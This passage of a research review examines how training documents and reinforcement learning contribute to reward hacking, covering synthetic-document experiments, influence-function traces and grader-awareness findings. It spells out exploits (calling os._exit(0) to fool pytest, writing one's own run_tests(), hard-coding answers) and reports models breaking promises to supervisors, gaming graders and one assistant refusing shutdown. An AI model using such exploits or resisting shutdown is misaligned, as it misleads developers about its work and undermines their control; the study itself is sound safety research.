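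However, the documents did not describe the kind of cheating that occurred. The model wrote the expected test results into its code and did not use the early exit. If the documents caused this, they did so by making cheating in general more likely, and a search for texts about hard-coded answers would not have found them. The evidence is thin because there were only two runs per condition and their results varied a lot. In the runs without documents, the model also spent most of its training learning to keep its reasoning short, which left it less opportunity to discover any exploit.

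These results contradict Anthropic's first study less than they appear to. The documents in which Claude never cheats contained no instructions for cheating, and they reduced hacking. The documents that condemn the exit call explain how it works, and the models were then trained on tasks that rewarded it. An author's disapproval seems to have little effect when the document describes a method that later earns reward.

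### Opposite beliefs about the grader

In Anthropic's first study, a model might have hacked more because it believed that hacking earns reward, or because it was imitating the Claude described in the documents. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by using documents that describe only what graders and other parties prefer. They never describe how an AI model behaves, so the model has no behavior to imitate.

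The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. For the other, the preferences were reversed. If R is the rate of a behaviour f, G the grader and D the developer, the measure is

gap = R(G wants f, D wants the opposite) − R(G wants the opposite, D wants f).

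They needed the second party because of a problem they call belief transfer. In early trials, they described only one party's preference at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership got documents about a fictional EU law requiring list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python. It reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote list comprehensions. A model that tries to please its users could similarly assume that they share the grader's preferences. When the documents give the two parties conflicting preferences, the model has to choose which to satisfy.

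In the honesty test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish a coding task. The researchers ran the test on two versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
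| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% broke the promise | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% broke the promise | 9% | 78 points |

These documents had large effects even though they contain no exploit and no code, but they didn't teach the model to lie. Before training on any documents, the late version already broke its promise about as often as it did after coming to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task. Its behaviour changed when it came to believe that the grader rewards honesty. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate, perhaps because both made honesty more prominent.

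The size of the effect also depended on the model's earlier training. With list comprehensions as the behaviour, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary GPT-OSS-120B and 86 points for a version that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. For Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. A text about what graders reward may thus have little effect on a model but a large effect on a later version of it. An investigator who computes influence on the base model could give the text a low score and miss its effect on the finished model.

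Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. Models that could state the new belief when asked often failed to recall it during a task, so the researchers stopped mixing in ordinary text. For the same reason, they dropped a tag that earlier work had put before each document to keep the belief from coming up everywhere. They warn that if the method finds no effect in a new model, the recipe may be the cause. The recipe may also explain why some GPT-OSS models did not learn to cheat from the UK institute's documents.

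### General talk about AI throughout pretraining

All these experiments added documents to a model that had finished most or all of its pretraining. Tice and colleagues instead pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model got unfiltered data, and another got data filtered with the keyword filter for AI-related text described in the discussion of corpus search. Two more got the unfiltered data plus synthetic stories, articles and papers about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1 percent of the total. The AI systems behave badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

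The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. They had written the synthetic documents around 2,671 of the questions, with thousands of documents for each, and held back the other 1,503 to test whether the effects extended to questions the documents didn't cover.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, questions covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
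|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The rise from 45 to 51 percent is weak evidence that stories about AI behaving badly make a model behave badly. A model that picked at random between two options would score 50 percent, and there was no rise on the held-back questions. After supervised fine-tuning and preference training, the model with the extra bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that if a model has a clearer notion of bad behaviour, it may be easier to train the model not to behave that way.

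Documents about well-behaved AI had a much bigger effect, and it lasted through the later training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on them then chose the misaligned option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model.

The filtered model is the most interesting of the four for tracing, because the researchers removed real documents from a pretraining corpus and pretrained again. Hardly anyone can run this retraining test, because it takes about 20,000 GPU-hours per model. The drop of 14 to 18 points is consistent with ordinary writing about AI having contributed to the misaligned choices. But the filter also removed favourable writing about AI and much unrelated text, so the result can't show which documents were responsible. The compute required also limited the study to one run per condition.

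The study measured answers to multiple-choice questions, not reward hacking, and the models' later training did not include reinforcement learning against a grader. An essay about AI systems that cheat could plausibly affect how often a model writes an exit call, but the study did not test this.

### Dose

The synthetic documents in these experiments are far denser than anything a model would meet on the subject in ordinary pretraining.

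| Study | Synthetic text | Share of the training stage |
|---|---|---|
| Nathan Hu and colleagues | 92 or 150 million tokens, used three times | All |
| Golechha and colleagues | about 150 million tokens over two passes | All |
| Yuepeng Hu and colleagues | about 47,000 documents, used twice | All |
| Højmark and colleagues | 10 million tokens per belief, two beliefs per model | All |
| Jose and Stastny | about 200 million tokens | Half |
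| Tice and colleagues | about 5.5 billion tokens | 1% |

The absolute amounts are plausible. The web may well contain 150 million tokens of writing about misbehaving AI, which is equivalent to ten thousand research papers of 15,000 tokens each. But that would be only 0.0025 percent of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, which has 5.9 trillion tokens. Reaching even the 1 percent used in the most diluted experiments would take 59 billion tokens on the subject. A synthetic set also repeats the same few claims in thousands of forms, without the disagreement found among real authors.

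Where the documents appear in training also matters. Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of their documents in only the last 1 percent of training, and this changed the base model more than spreading eleven times as many tokens over the whole run. After the later training, the results were similar, with the model making misaligned choices 15.2 percent of the time with the late documents and 13.2 percent with the spread-out ones. Most natural documents are scattered through pretraining, so their effect per token is probably smaller than these experiments suggest.

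A smaller set of documents can still produce more than a proportional share of the effect measured at 150 million tokens, because the effect levels off early in training. Nathan Hu and colleagues checked their models during training and saw changes at the first checkpoint, after about 15 million tokens. Most of the change had happened by 59 million tokens, and the rest of the documents added nothing. Jose and Stastny cite earlier work in which about 5 million tokens were enough to implant a belief that affected behaviour in related situations.

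The amount of text needed to change a model's behaviour also depends on what the model has already learned. Jose and Stastny wrote 59 million tokens of documents in which reward hackers judge ethical questions by consequences, a link that ordinary text does not make. A model trained on them gave such judgements noticeably more often after it had learned to hack. They also wrote 200 million tokens presenting reward hacking as acceptable. A model trained on these described reward hacking favourably when asked, but once it had learned to hack, it became more misaligned than hackers that had not trained on the documents. The researchers suspect that pretraining had tied reward hacking to misalignment too firmly for their documents to undo. If so, natural text has had a strong effect through sheer quantity, and synthetic documents are a poor guide to the size of that effect.

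Researchers could settle the matter by reducing the share of documents about reward hacking in steps, with the same reinforcement learning each time, until the documents were as rare as they are on the web. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number of documents would be enough in a larger corpus or whether the number would have to grow with the corpus. The smallest amount that Anthropic's first study tested for an effect is equivalent to about 15,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each. Experiments on that scale don't support attributing the exit call to a single article.

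## What reinforcement learning adds to the documents

Adding documents and then training shows whether they can influence a model, but a developer tracing an exploit usually starts with a model that has already been through reinforcement learning. A pretraining corpus is fixed, but each round of reinforcement learning trains on attempts that depend on the weights from the round before. An article about the exit call can therefore affect the final model indirectly, by making the model more likely to try the call and be rewarded for it. Ordinary influence functions assume a fixed dataset, so they miss this indirect effect. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) warns that the resulting error may grow exponentially from round to round.

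### The chance that the exploit ever earns reward

Suppose a model writes the exit call with probability p in each attempt, and p stays the same until an exploit earns reward. The chance of at least one exploit in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| p | Expected exploits in 20,000 attempts | Chance of at least one in 20,000 | Chance of at least one in 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.02 | 2% | 18% |
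| 0.00001 | 0.2 | 18% | 86% |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 86% | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 20 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Suppose that some documents raise p from 0.00001 to 0.0001. The call is still so rare that a sample of a thousand attempts would probably not include it, but the chance that it turns up during 20,000 attempts rises from 18 to 86 percent. If reward then makes the call appear in half of all attempts in the runs where it turns up, reward has multiplied its frequency by 5,000 and the documents only by ten. Yet without the documents, most runs would have had no exploit to reward. Averaged over many runs, the final exploit rate would be about 43 percent with the documents and 9 percent without them.

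The documents make this much difference only when p × N is near 1. In a run of 200,000 attempts, the model without the documents would also have an 86 percent chance of finding the exploit. Anything else that raises p can have the same effect, which may be why the model in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment learned to cheat from a system prompt alone. Chance may also explain why the model never learned to cheat in some of Jose and Stastny's runs.

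One rewarded attempt may not be enough. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examines whether agents in a game world learn to switch to a new action after their own failures. When the agents were trained with GRPO, learning was close to all or nothing and depended on the expected number of groups of attempts containing a success with the new action. If the exit call needed ten such groups, p = 0.0001 would also be too low for a run of 20,000 attempts, and documents would have to raise p to about 0.0005.

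How strongly training reinforces an exploit also depends on the task. Say the model makes 16 attempts at a hard task, and only the one with the exit call passes. GRPO scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward is from the group's average, so this attempt scores 3.9 and gets strong reinforcement. On an easy task where the other 15 attempts pass honestly, all 16 rewards are equal and the exploit gets no reinforcement.

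### Choosing the checkpoint

An influence score computed at the final weights can miss a document that determined whether the model found the exploit. This is partly because the gradient of log p shrinks as p, the probability of the exploit, approaches 1. The log-odds query from Yu and colleagues would correct for this shrinkage.

The larger problem is that an influence function describes small changes near the final weights, and all the models near those weights have learned the exploit. The comparison that matters is with a run that never found the exploit, which ends with very different weights. A document could be the reason a run found the exploit and still have an influence score close to zero.

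The last checkpoint before reinforcement learning is a better place to study the documents' effects. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls it the pre-RL alignment checkpoint, and uses the term for the alignment-relevant properties a model has acquired from pretraining, midtraining and early fine-tuning. The discovery calculation uses log p at this checkpoint. Documents that raise p tenfold raise log p by 2.3, whatever happens later. The weights are also closer to the ones the documents produced, because reinforcement learning has not yet changed them.

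The starting probability affects how fast an exploit spreads as well as whether it appears. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, borrows from population genetics to predict this. If a fraction π of attempts show a behaviour and their average advantage over other attempts is Ā, the behaviour's log-weight grows in each batch by

Δθ = κη · π · Ā,

where κη is a constant for the training recipe. With the constant fitted on a single run, predictions based on this equation had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains in different parts of the reward across 318 runs.

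Under the equation, growth is very slow at first. While the behaviour is rare and Ā stays constant, π grows by about cπ² per batch, where c = κηĀ, so the behaviour needs roughly 1/(cπ) batches to become common. If c is 10, a behaviour that starts at π = 0.001 needs about 100 batches, and one that starts at π = 0.0001 needs about 1,000. In a run of 500 batches, only the first would become common.

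In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, texts about what graders reward had their largest effect late in reinforcement learning, so someone looking for such texts should compute influence scores at several later checkpoints as well as the earlier one.

### Estimating the probability while it is low

Measuring a small probability by counting takes many attempts. An investigator who wants to tell an exploit probability of 0.00001 from one of 0.0001 might need 300,000 attempts, which should contain about 3 exploits at the lower probability and 30 at the higher.

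EleutherAI tried to get by with fewer attempts by using importance sampling. The researchers begin the model's reasoning with an opening that tends to lead to an exploit, let the model continue, and correct for how unlikely the model was to write that opening itself:

estimated rate = average of E · p(opening) / q(opening).

E is 1 if the attempt ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise, p is the probability that the model being studied would write the opening, and q is the probability that the opening's actual source would write it. If the source writes an opening once in a hundred times and the model would write it once in a million, an exploit that follows counts as p/q = 0.0001 of an exploit.

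The openings have to be text the model would be likely to write itself, or their weights become tiny. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a second copy of the model on exploits without reasoning, then let this "donor" reason before answering. The donor still produced an exploit in about 34 percent of cases, and its reasoning usually mentioned the plan. At the first checkpoint, the donor's ten-word openings led the original model to an exploit 4.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for openings written by Claude.

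The model was GPT-OSS-20B, and the tasks were 1,200 coding problems with hints about weaknesses in their graders. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning to train the model on 14 types of exploit, because it saved compute and gave a predictable learning curve. They then measured how often the model used ten other types.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
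|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.003 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |

The estimates for the first three checkpoints are too low by two to five orders of magnitude, and the estimate for the last is above 1, which is impossible for a rate. A method this noisy could not detect a tenfold increase in p caused by the documents.

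The trend in the estimates was more useful. Their slope over the first two or three checkpoints perfectly separated six cases in which the exploit rate later passed 10 percent from ten in which it did not. But eight of those ten came from control models that had not trained on exploits, so the test was much easier than predicting the outcome of a real training run.

EleutherAI attributes the low estimates to the openings, which were all about exploiting the grader. Most early exploits looked accidental, in that ordinary reasoning happened to end in code that fooled the grader, so the openings missed the most common route. At checkpoint 15, 62.5 percent of the 56 exploits followed reasoning that contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". At checkpoint 44, the figure was 16.7 percent of 192 exploits.

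If reinforcement learning works the same way, transcripts from the end of training are poor queries for the earlier checkpoint. They would be full of deliberate reasoning about graders, and the documents that make such reasoning likely may have had little to do with the first exit call. Tracing the few exploits that the earlier model produces itself would be better. Ordinary scripts that end a process with `os._exit(0)` might then rightly rank highly, because they make the accident more likely. This is still a guess, since the hints and the fine-tuning on exploits could both have affected how the early exploits arose.

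### Predicting when hacking takes over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on LeetCode programming problems, with 19.3 million attempts in all, using Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. Some models that hacked more often at the start reached the onset later than models that had hardly hacked. The same starting model could also reach it at very different times, depending on the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate.

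Most of the runs had a loophole similar to the exit call. The prompt says that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution, but does not show the function. A model can write its own version, and the grader gives full reward if that version passes. In a smaller set of runs, the model could earn full reward by hard-coding the answers to the prompt's examples.

SimHack simulates training without using the model's weights. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that an attempt is correct, a hack or something else. At each step, it samples attempts from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities for all problems. The updates use parameters that describe how rewarded attempts at one problem change behaviour on the others. Deng and colleagues fitted these parameters to ten runs of the smaller model and simulated each of eight training recipes for the larger one 100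 times.

SimHack's predicted median onset was off by 11.3 percent on average across eight recipes. An estimate from five real runs of the same recipe was off by 23.5 percent, because onset times vary widely between runs. SimHack also ranked the recipes by risk more accurately, with a correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67. One recipe had zero error under both methods, probably because its low learning rate kept every run below the threshold. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error would be 12.9 percent.

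Hacking began earlier when the model made more attempts per problem, as the discovery calculation suggests. Putting the easy problems first also led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. The researchers think this is because the hard problems are then grouped at the end, where few correct solutions compete with the hacks. They used the simulator to choose four new orders for the same problems, and in real training hacking began 96.6 percent later on average than with four standard orders. The model's training documents were the same throughout, so a developer can delay an exploit without changing them.

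SimHack can also rank problems by how strongly a rewarded hack on one spreads to the others. One of the top three asks for the number of ways to colour a grid, and in one attempt the model returned fixed answers for three grid sizes and zero for all others. Such hard-coding was at first much rarer than wrong programs that happened to pass the examples, but it later became dominant. The ranking is a prediction from the fitted simulator, not a measured effect of removing those problems. If it is right, exploits originate partly in the training tasks, which a search of the documents would not examine.

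The simulator could also help measure the effect of documents. An investigator could train one model with a set of documents and one without, measure both models' starting probabilities, and simulate the same reinforcement learning for each. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while a single real run of the larger model took about 49, so this would take much less compute than repeating the training many times. However, nobody has shown that the fitted parameters carry over between models trained on different documents. The exploit must also be common enough to measure for each problem. Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 attempts per problem, which would usually miss an exploit with a probability of 0.0001.

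### Which pressures spread a trait

Reward can also spread habits that do not earn it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 if an attempt shows a trait and 0 otherwise, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that attempt's probability. The trait's average frequency T then changes by

T(t+1) − T(t) = Cov(ω, s).

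Suppose 10 percent of attempts mention the grader. If training multiplies the probability of these attempts by 1.18 and that of the others by 0.98, the covariance between the multiplier and mentioning the grader is 0.018, and the share rises to 11.8 percent. The share rises even if mentioning the grader doesn't help an attempt pass, as long as mentioning it and passing tend to occur together. In the paper's toy experiments, reward followed the same path each time, but the trait spread differently depending on which actions had it.

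Documents could affect the covariance as well as the starting frequency. For example, a model trained on a corpus in which cheating models always talk about their graders might cheat and talk about graders in the same attempts. Rewarding the exit call would then make talk about graders more common, and anyone tracing that talk would have to account for the documents that linked it to cheating.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses the same question more generally. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that quantifies the training pressures on a trait, and tests it on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. The aim is to find which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can change those pressures. Applied to an exploit,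 the framework would measure reward's contribution, which a document trace leaves out.

Redwood Research has a simpler model of how the two parts combine, in which a pattern of thinking becomes common if it was likely to begin with and leads to behaviour that training reinforces. *Physics of RL* uses a toy version to study when an AI model ends up reasoning about reward. More diverse training tasks could offset a lower starting probability of such reasoning. With both quantities on logarithmic scales, the boundary between runs that produced it and runs that didn't was roughly a straight line. If real training behaves like this, removing documents about graders might prevent reward-seeking in a narrow training run but not in a broader one.

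### Scoring the attempts themselves

Attribution can also start from saved copies of the model's own attempts. Because the data changes during training, Hu, Wu and colleagues look at one round at a time. The batch is fixed within a round, so they can score each record by how well its gradient matches the query's, as TracIn does. For the exit call, this could identify the rewarded attempts that made the call more likely in a given round. The method scores episodes rather than documents, so it complements a document trace. It has to be used early, because the scores degrade into noise as training converges.

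A record's score for one round can misrepresent its effect on the whole run. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found records in a simulated moon-landing task that seemed harmful in the short term but improved the final policy. Its method follows a record's effect through later rounds, including the effect on what the model samples next. On two simulated robots, the method's predictions had rank correlations of 0.19 and 0.22 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn.

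Leaving out the effect on later sampling hardly changed these results, but the test covered only two consecutive rounds, and the researchers say the effect may be larger elsewhere. It is probably larger for the first rewarded exit call, because without it the model might not have tried the call again for thousands of attempts.

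## What a successful trace reveals about where the exploit came from

A trace confirmed by retraining identifies documents that made the exploit more likely, but not how they did so. An investigator has to infer that from what the top-ranked documents have in common, and most patterns fit more than one explanation. This step was easy in the auditing game because the planted documents stated outright which errors reward models make, but ordinary text is rarely so explicit.

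### Patterns in a ranked list

The table lists five patterns that could appear in a ranking for the exit call, each with a rival explanation and a test that could help tell the two apart.

| Top-ranked documents | What they suggest | Rival explanation | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming manuals and scripts | A general skill: the model worked out the exploit from what it knows about exit codes | The documents only share syntax with the call | Repeat the trace with a grader that the call would not fool, and subtract the scores |
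| Descriptions of the cheat | A learned recipe | The model would have found the exploit by trial and error | Retrain without the descriptions, or check whether the model also finds a loophole that no document describes |
| Texts about AI models gaming graders | A learned expectation about how AI models behave | The texts share words with the model's reasoning | Train copies of the model on matched texts in which AI models do or do not game graders |
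| Texts about exams and marking | An analogy with students who write what the examiner wants | Words such as "test" and "grade" also occur in programming | Rewrite the texts without those words and score them again |
| No concentration | Many weak sources, or an exploit learned mainly from reward | The method is too noisy, or the sample left out the influential documents | Plant an exploit with a known source and check that the method finds it |

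Hu, Wright and colleagues ran a version of the test for texts about AI models. One of their two sets of documents about Claude increased reward hacking, and the other reduced it.

A real ranking would probably mix several patterns. If manuals and stories about cheating AI models both rank highly, the investigator could explain the exit call in the prompt and repeat the trace. The manuals should then lose influence, because the prompt already supplies what they teach, while documents that affect the model's willingness to cheat should remain influential.

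### A refusal to be shut down

The best-known lists of this kind come from a 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues, who used pretrained models of two sizes to trace an answer given by an early version of Anthropic's assistant. Asked whether it consented to being shut down, the assistant had declined, explaining that it enjoyed living and learning. For the model with 810 million weights, the top sequences included one about Anglican bishops in the American colonies, and they shared little with the answer except words such as "continue" and "existing".

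For the model with 52 billion weights, the top sequence was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which the computer HAL wants the crew to stay. Another sequence, unrelated to AI, described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. The researchers saw a common theme of wanting to go on living, though that is their own reading of the list. In the table's terms, HAL suggests a learned expectation about AI and the desert story suggests a human analogy, so even this short list does not settle where the refusal came from. Nobody appears to have retrained a model without these passages.

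In a related example, an assistant asked to plan paperclip production like a superintelligent agent proposed defending its factory against attempts to shut it down. The most influential sequences for the larger model were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and many discussed the thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips at any cost. In a talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Roger Grosse added that the same question about staplers did not produce a similar answer. This comparison comes closer to a test, and it suggests that the model was imitating texts about one scenario, not showing a general tendency to pursue goals ruthlessly. The equivalent for the exit call would be to try the model on an obscure test tool with the same weakness. If it cheats only with pytest, it has probably learned a recipe specific to that tool.

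The most consistent finding was that matches became more abstract as models got larger. English sequences that influenced the refusal had almost no effect on its Korean and Turkish translations in the smallest model, but in the largest they affected the translations as much as the English original. Someone who traces an exploit in a small stand-in model may therefore find only documents that share its words, when the full-sized model would have led them to documents that share its meaning.

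Grosse and colleagues also found that the order of phrases matters. They invented a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much various sentences influenced the model's probability of completing the statement with the name. Rewording the sentence hardly mattered as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence fell sharply, and what remained came from the name alone, since deleting the rest of the sentence made no difference.

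Training has since confirmed this finding. According to Grosse's talk, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts stated in one order and tested it on the reverse order, where it did no better than chance. This effect, now called the reversal curse, affects how investigators should read a ranking for the exit call, because the call comes after a description of the task in the query. A document with the advice "to make pytest report success, call `os._exit(0)`" has the same order. One with the call first and its effect second could rank much lower, although a human reader would learn the same thing from both. An investigator can check for this by swapping the phrases and scoring both versions.

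### Facts and procedures

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Laura Ruis and colleagues, compared how models answer factual questions with how they solve simple mathematics problems. It scored 5 million pretraining documents for two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. The answer appeared in the 500 highest-scoring documents for 55 percent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger. For the mathematics problems, the figures were 7 percent and zero.

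The top documents for mathematics often showed how to do the calculation. For problems about finding the slope of a line, the top 100 documents included code or formulas for slopes in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger. A document that helped with one slope problem also tended to help with others that used different numbers. This correlation mostly disappeared when the researchers used control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. That is a good follow-up test because it addresses the rival explanation that the documents merely resembled the questions. However, the formatting of the steps still seemed to explain some of the correlation.

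The sample contained only 2.5 billion tokens, so documents with the worked answers might have ranked first in a search of the whole corpus. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because some of the answers were in the sample and still ranked low. They also checked their method by retraining, though only on fine-tuning data. Removing the most influential examples lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy more than removing random ones.

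Later training experiments support the general idea that models can learn skills from procedures. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that different kinds of artificial sequences improve different skills. Training on nested brackets, for example, helped models recall information from earlier in a text. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports similar gains, which vanished when the researchers shuffled the sequences, so the gains depended on the structure of the sequences and not just the mix of tokens. Neither study shows that Command R learned to compute slopes from the documents at the top of its rankings.

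If the exit call works like a fact, an article that describes it should rank highly. If it works like a procedure, the top documents might be scripts that use exit codes to control what another program does next, and the article might not be among them even if it was in the corpus. Researchers could test this by tracing several exploits of the same grader and checking whether the same documents score highly for all of them, with honest solutions as the control.

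### Claude Opus 4.8 and the unnamed grader

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) describes early training snapshots of the model that reasoned about a grader although their tasks didn't mention one. This behavior is a good candidate for tracing.

In one task, the model had to add a promotional post to a business's scheduling tool and keep hashtags out of the text. While deciding whether to add a signature, it listed what "the grader" probably checked, such as whether the post contained a particular code and no hashtags. In another task, it considered whether the choice between two equivalent settings in a web analytics tool would matter to the grader. In a third, it had to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. It speculated that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date instead of asking the user about the problem.

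These tasks mostly involved operating a computer through its graphical interface. They contained hints that no ordinary user was present, such as a bare machine with a single usable application or unusually long instructions. Anthropic saw no clear cases of such open reasoning in the final model.

An automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts found that in about 0.1 percent of episodes, the model speculated about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's requirements. Sometimes it submitted an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong.

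Anthropic also searched the model's internal activity for reasoning about graders that did not appear in its output. It used a natural language autoencoder, which translates this activity into short descriptions, on fifty randomly chosen tokens from each of tens of thousands of reinforcement learning episodes. In around 5 percent of episodes, a classifier judged that the descriptions were about a grader even though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. In 0.5 percent of all episodes, including those whose prompts did mention grading, the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to game the grader. Anthropic does not trust the method to give precise rates, and thinks 5 percent could be an underestimate because it sampled so few tokens.

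The speculation did not lead to more bad behaviour in Anthropic's tests. But Claude Mythos Preview, which reviewed a draft of the assessment, pointed out that Anthropic had not tested specifically for models that game their training. Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be desirable.

The sections on the speculation describe how often it occurred and what form it took, but they don't explain where it came from or report any attempt to trace it to training data. Anthropic describes that data only in general terms, as public web text, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models.

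### Proposed origins

One reader of the contrastive-belief study by Højmark and colleagues suggested several ways a model could come to reason about graders. The broadest is that pretraining supplies concepts such as tests, evaluators and success criteria, and reinforcement learning strengthens them whenever they help earn reward. If so, the model should already represent graders before reinforcement learning, and no single kind of document has to stand out in a trace. The growing effect of beliefs about graders in OpenAI's o3 fits this account. The evidence from Opus 4.8 is harder to interpret, because the open speculation came early and the 5 percent figure for silent awareness is an average over training, which doesn't show whether that awareness rose or fell.

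A model could also infer a grader from the training tasks, much as a person would, because unit tests and very explicit instructions look like an assessment. The tasks would then be the main cause. Anthropic changed some tasks to look more like real use when training its later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Several coding habits changed considerably, but awareness of graders fell modestly at most, so obvious cues are probably not the whole explanation.

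The exploit could also come from texts about school. An instruction to solve a problem correctly resembles an exam question, and students often try to guess what the examiner wants to see. If the model learned the exploit this way, texts about exams and marking should rank highly in the trace.

The model's identity as an AI assistant could also matter. Papers and textbooks describe how developers train AI assistants to earn reward from a grader, and a model that has learned to call itself an AI assistant may apply that description to itself. If so, texts about AI training should rank highly, and the model should speculate less when it plays a human character doing the same task. The reader who proposed these last two ideas thought both might be too specific.

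Anthropic's synthetic data is another possible source. If some of the text from other models contained reasoning about graders, Opus 4.8 could have learned the habit from those demonstrations, as the models in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment learned to cheat from o4-mini. There is no public evidence for or against this, but Anthropic could check quickly with a keyword search.

### From documents about graders to a concept of a grader

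If documents about graders rank highly for the exit call, that supports the claim that giving those documents more weight would make the call more likely. They might have this effect just by strengthening the link between the word "pytest" and code that ends a process. The ranking therefore doesn't show that the model has a concept of a grader and uses it to cheat. That would require an internal pattern that becomes active when a grader is involved, however the text describes it, and that affects what the model does.

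Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested the link between documents and concepts from the concept side. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful advice, which made the models misaligned on unrelated questions. They then used sparse autoencoders to find internal features that had become more active, such as one for requests to play an evil assistant. Strengthening that single feature in an aligned version of Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent after the harmful fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect in the three models tested, so the features they identified do influence the behaviour.

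The researchers then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated each feature. Villains, domination and manipulation were recurring themes in the top documents. Further training on a feature's top 1,000 documents made the feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, but training on human-written documents from these rankings did not reliably make the models misaligned. Even after the researchers cleaned up the text and added matching prompts, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6 percent, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32 percent of the time. Training on new questions and answers that a language model wrote based on the same documents produced a rate as high as 10.4 percent, with few incoherent answers. In the same setting, questions and answers based on random documents produced a rate of 4.0 percent.

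The content of the documents therefore mattered, but so did either their question-and-answer format or their machine-written style. Vetter and colleagues call their attribution correlational. The million documents came from Olmo's corpus, since the four models' own training data is not public, and a document can activate a feature without having created it.

For the exit call, an investigator would need evidence for each step from the documents to the cheating. The model would need to have an internal pattern that is active before it writes the call, including in tasks that never mention grading. The pattern should respond to graders and not to every test file. Suppressing it should make exploits rarer without making the model worse at coding. Finally, removing the top-ranked documents from training should change how active the pattern is. Kowal and colleagues' method could suggest documents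 for this last step, because it traces an internal direction instead of a piece of text.

When Anthropic suppressed directions associated with grader awareness in Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the models earned less reward and showed less of three behaviours that Anthropic believes graders encourage. The effects were mostly on style and presentation. This suggests that the models use some representation of being graded, but it does not show which documents produced that representation.

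Such experiments need controls. When Anthropic suppressed directions in Opus 4.8 for a related concept, awareness of being evaluated, misaligned behaviour increased. Suppressing unrelated directions also increased it, but by less, and all the steering measurably lowered the quality of the model's output.

A document can also affect a behaviour through a feature that its subject doesn't suggest. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) predicts a behaviour from sparse-autoencoder features, then estimates how each fine-tuning example changes the prediction. Individual examples routinely affected several features in conflicting ways, and some had their largest effect on a feature they were not meant to change. An article about graders might make the exit call more likely mainly through a feature for ending programs.

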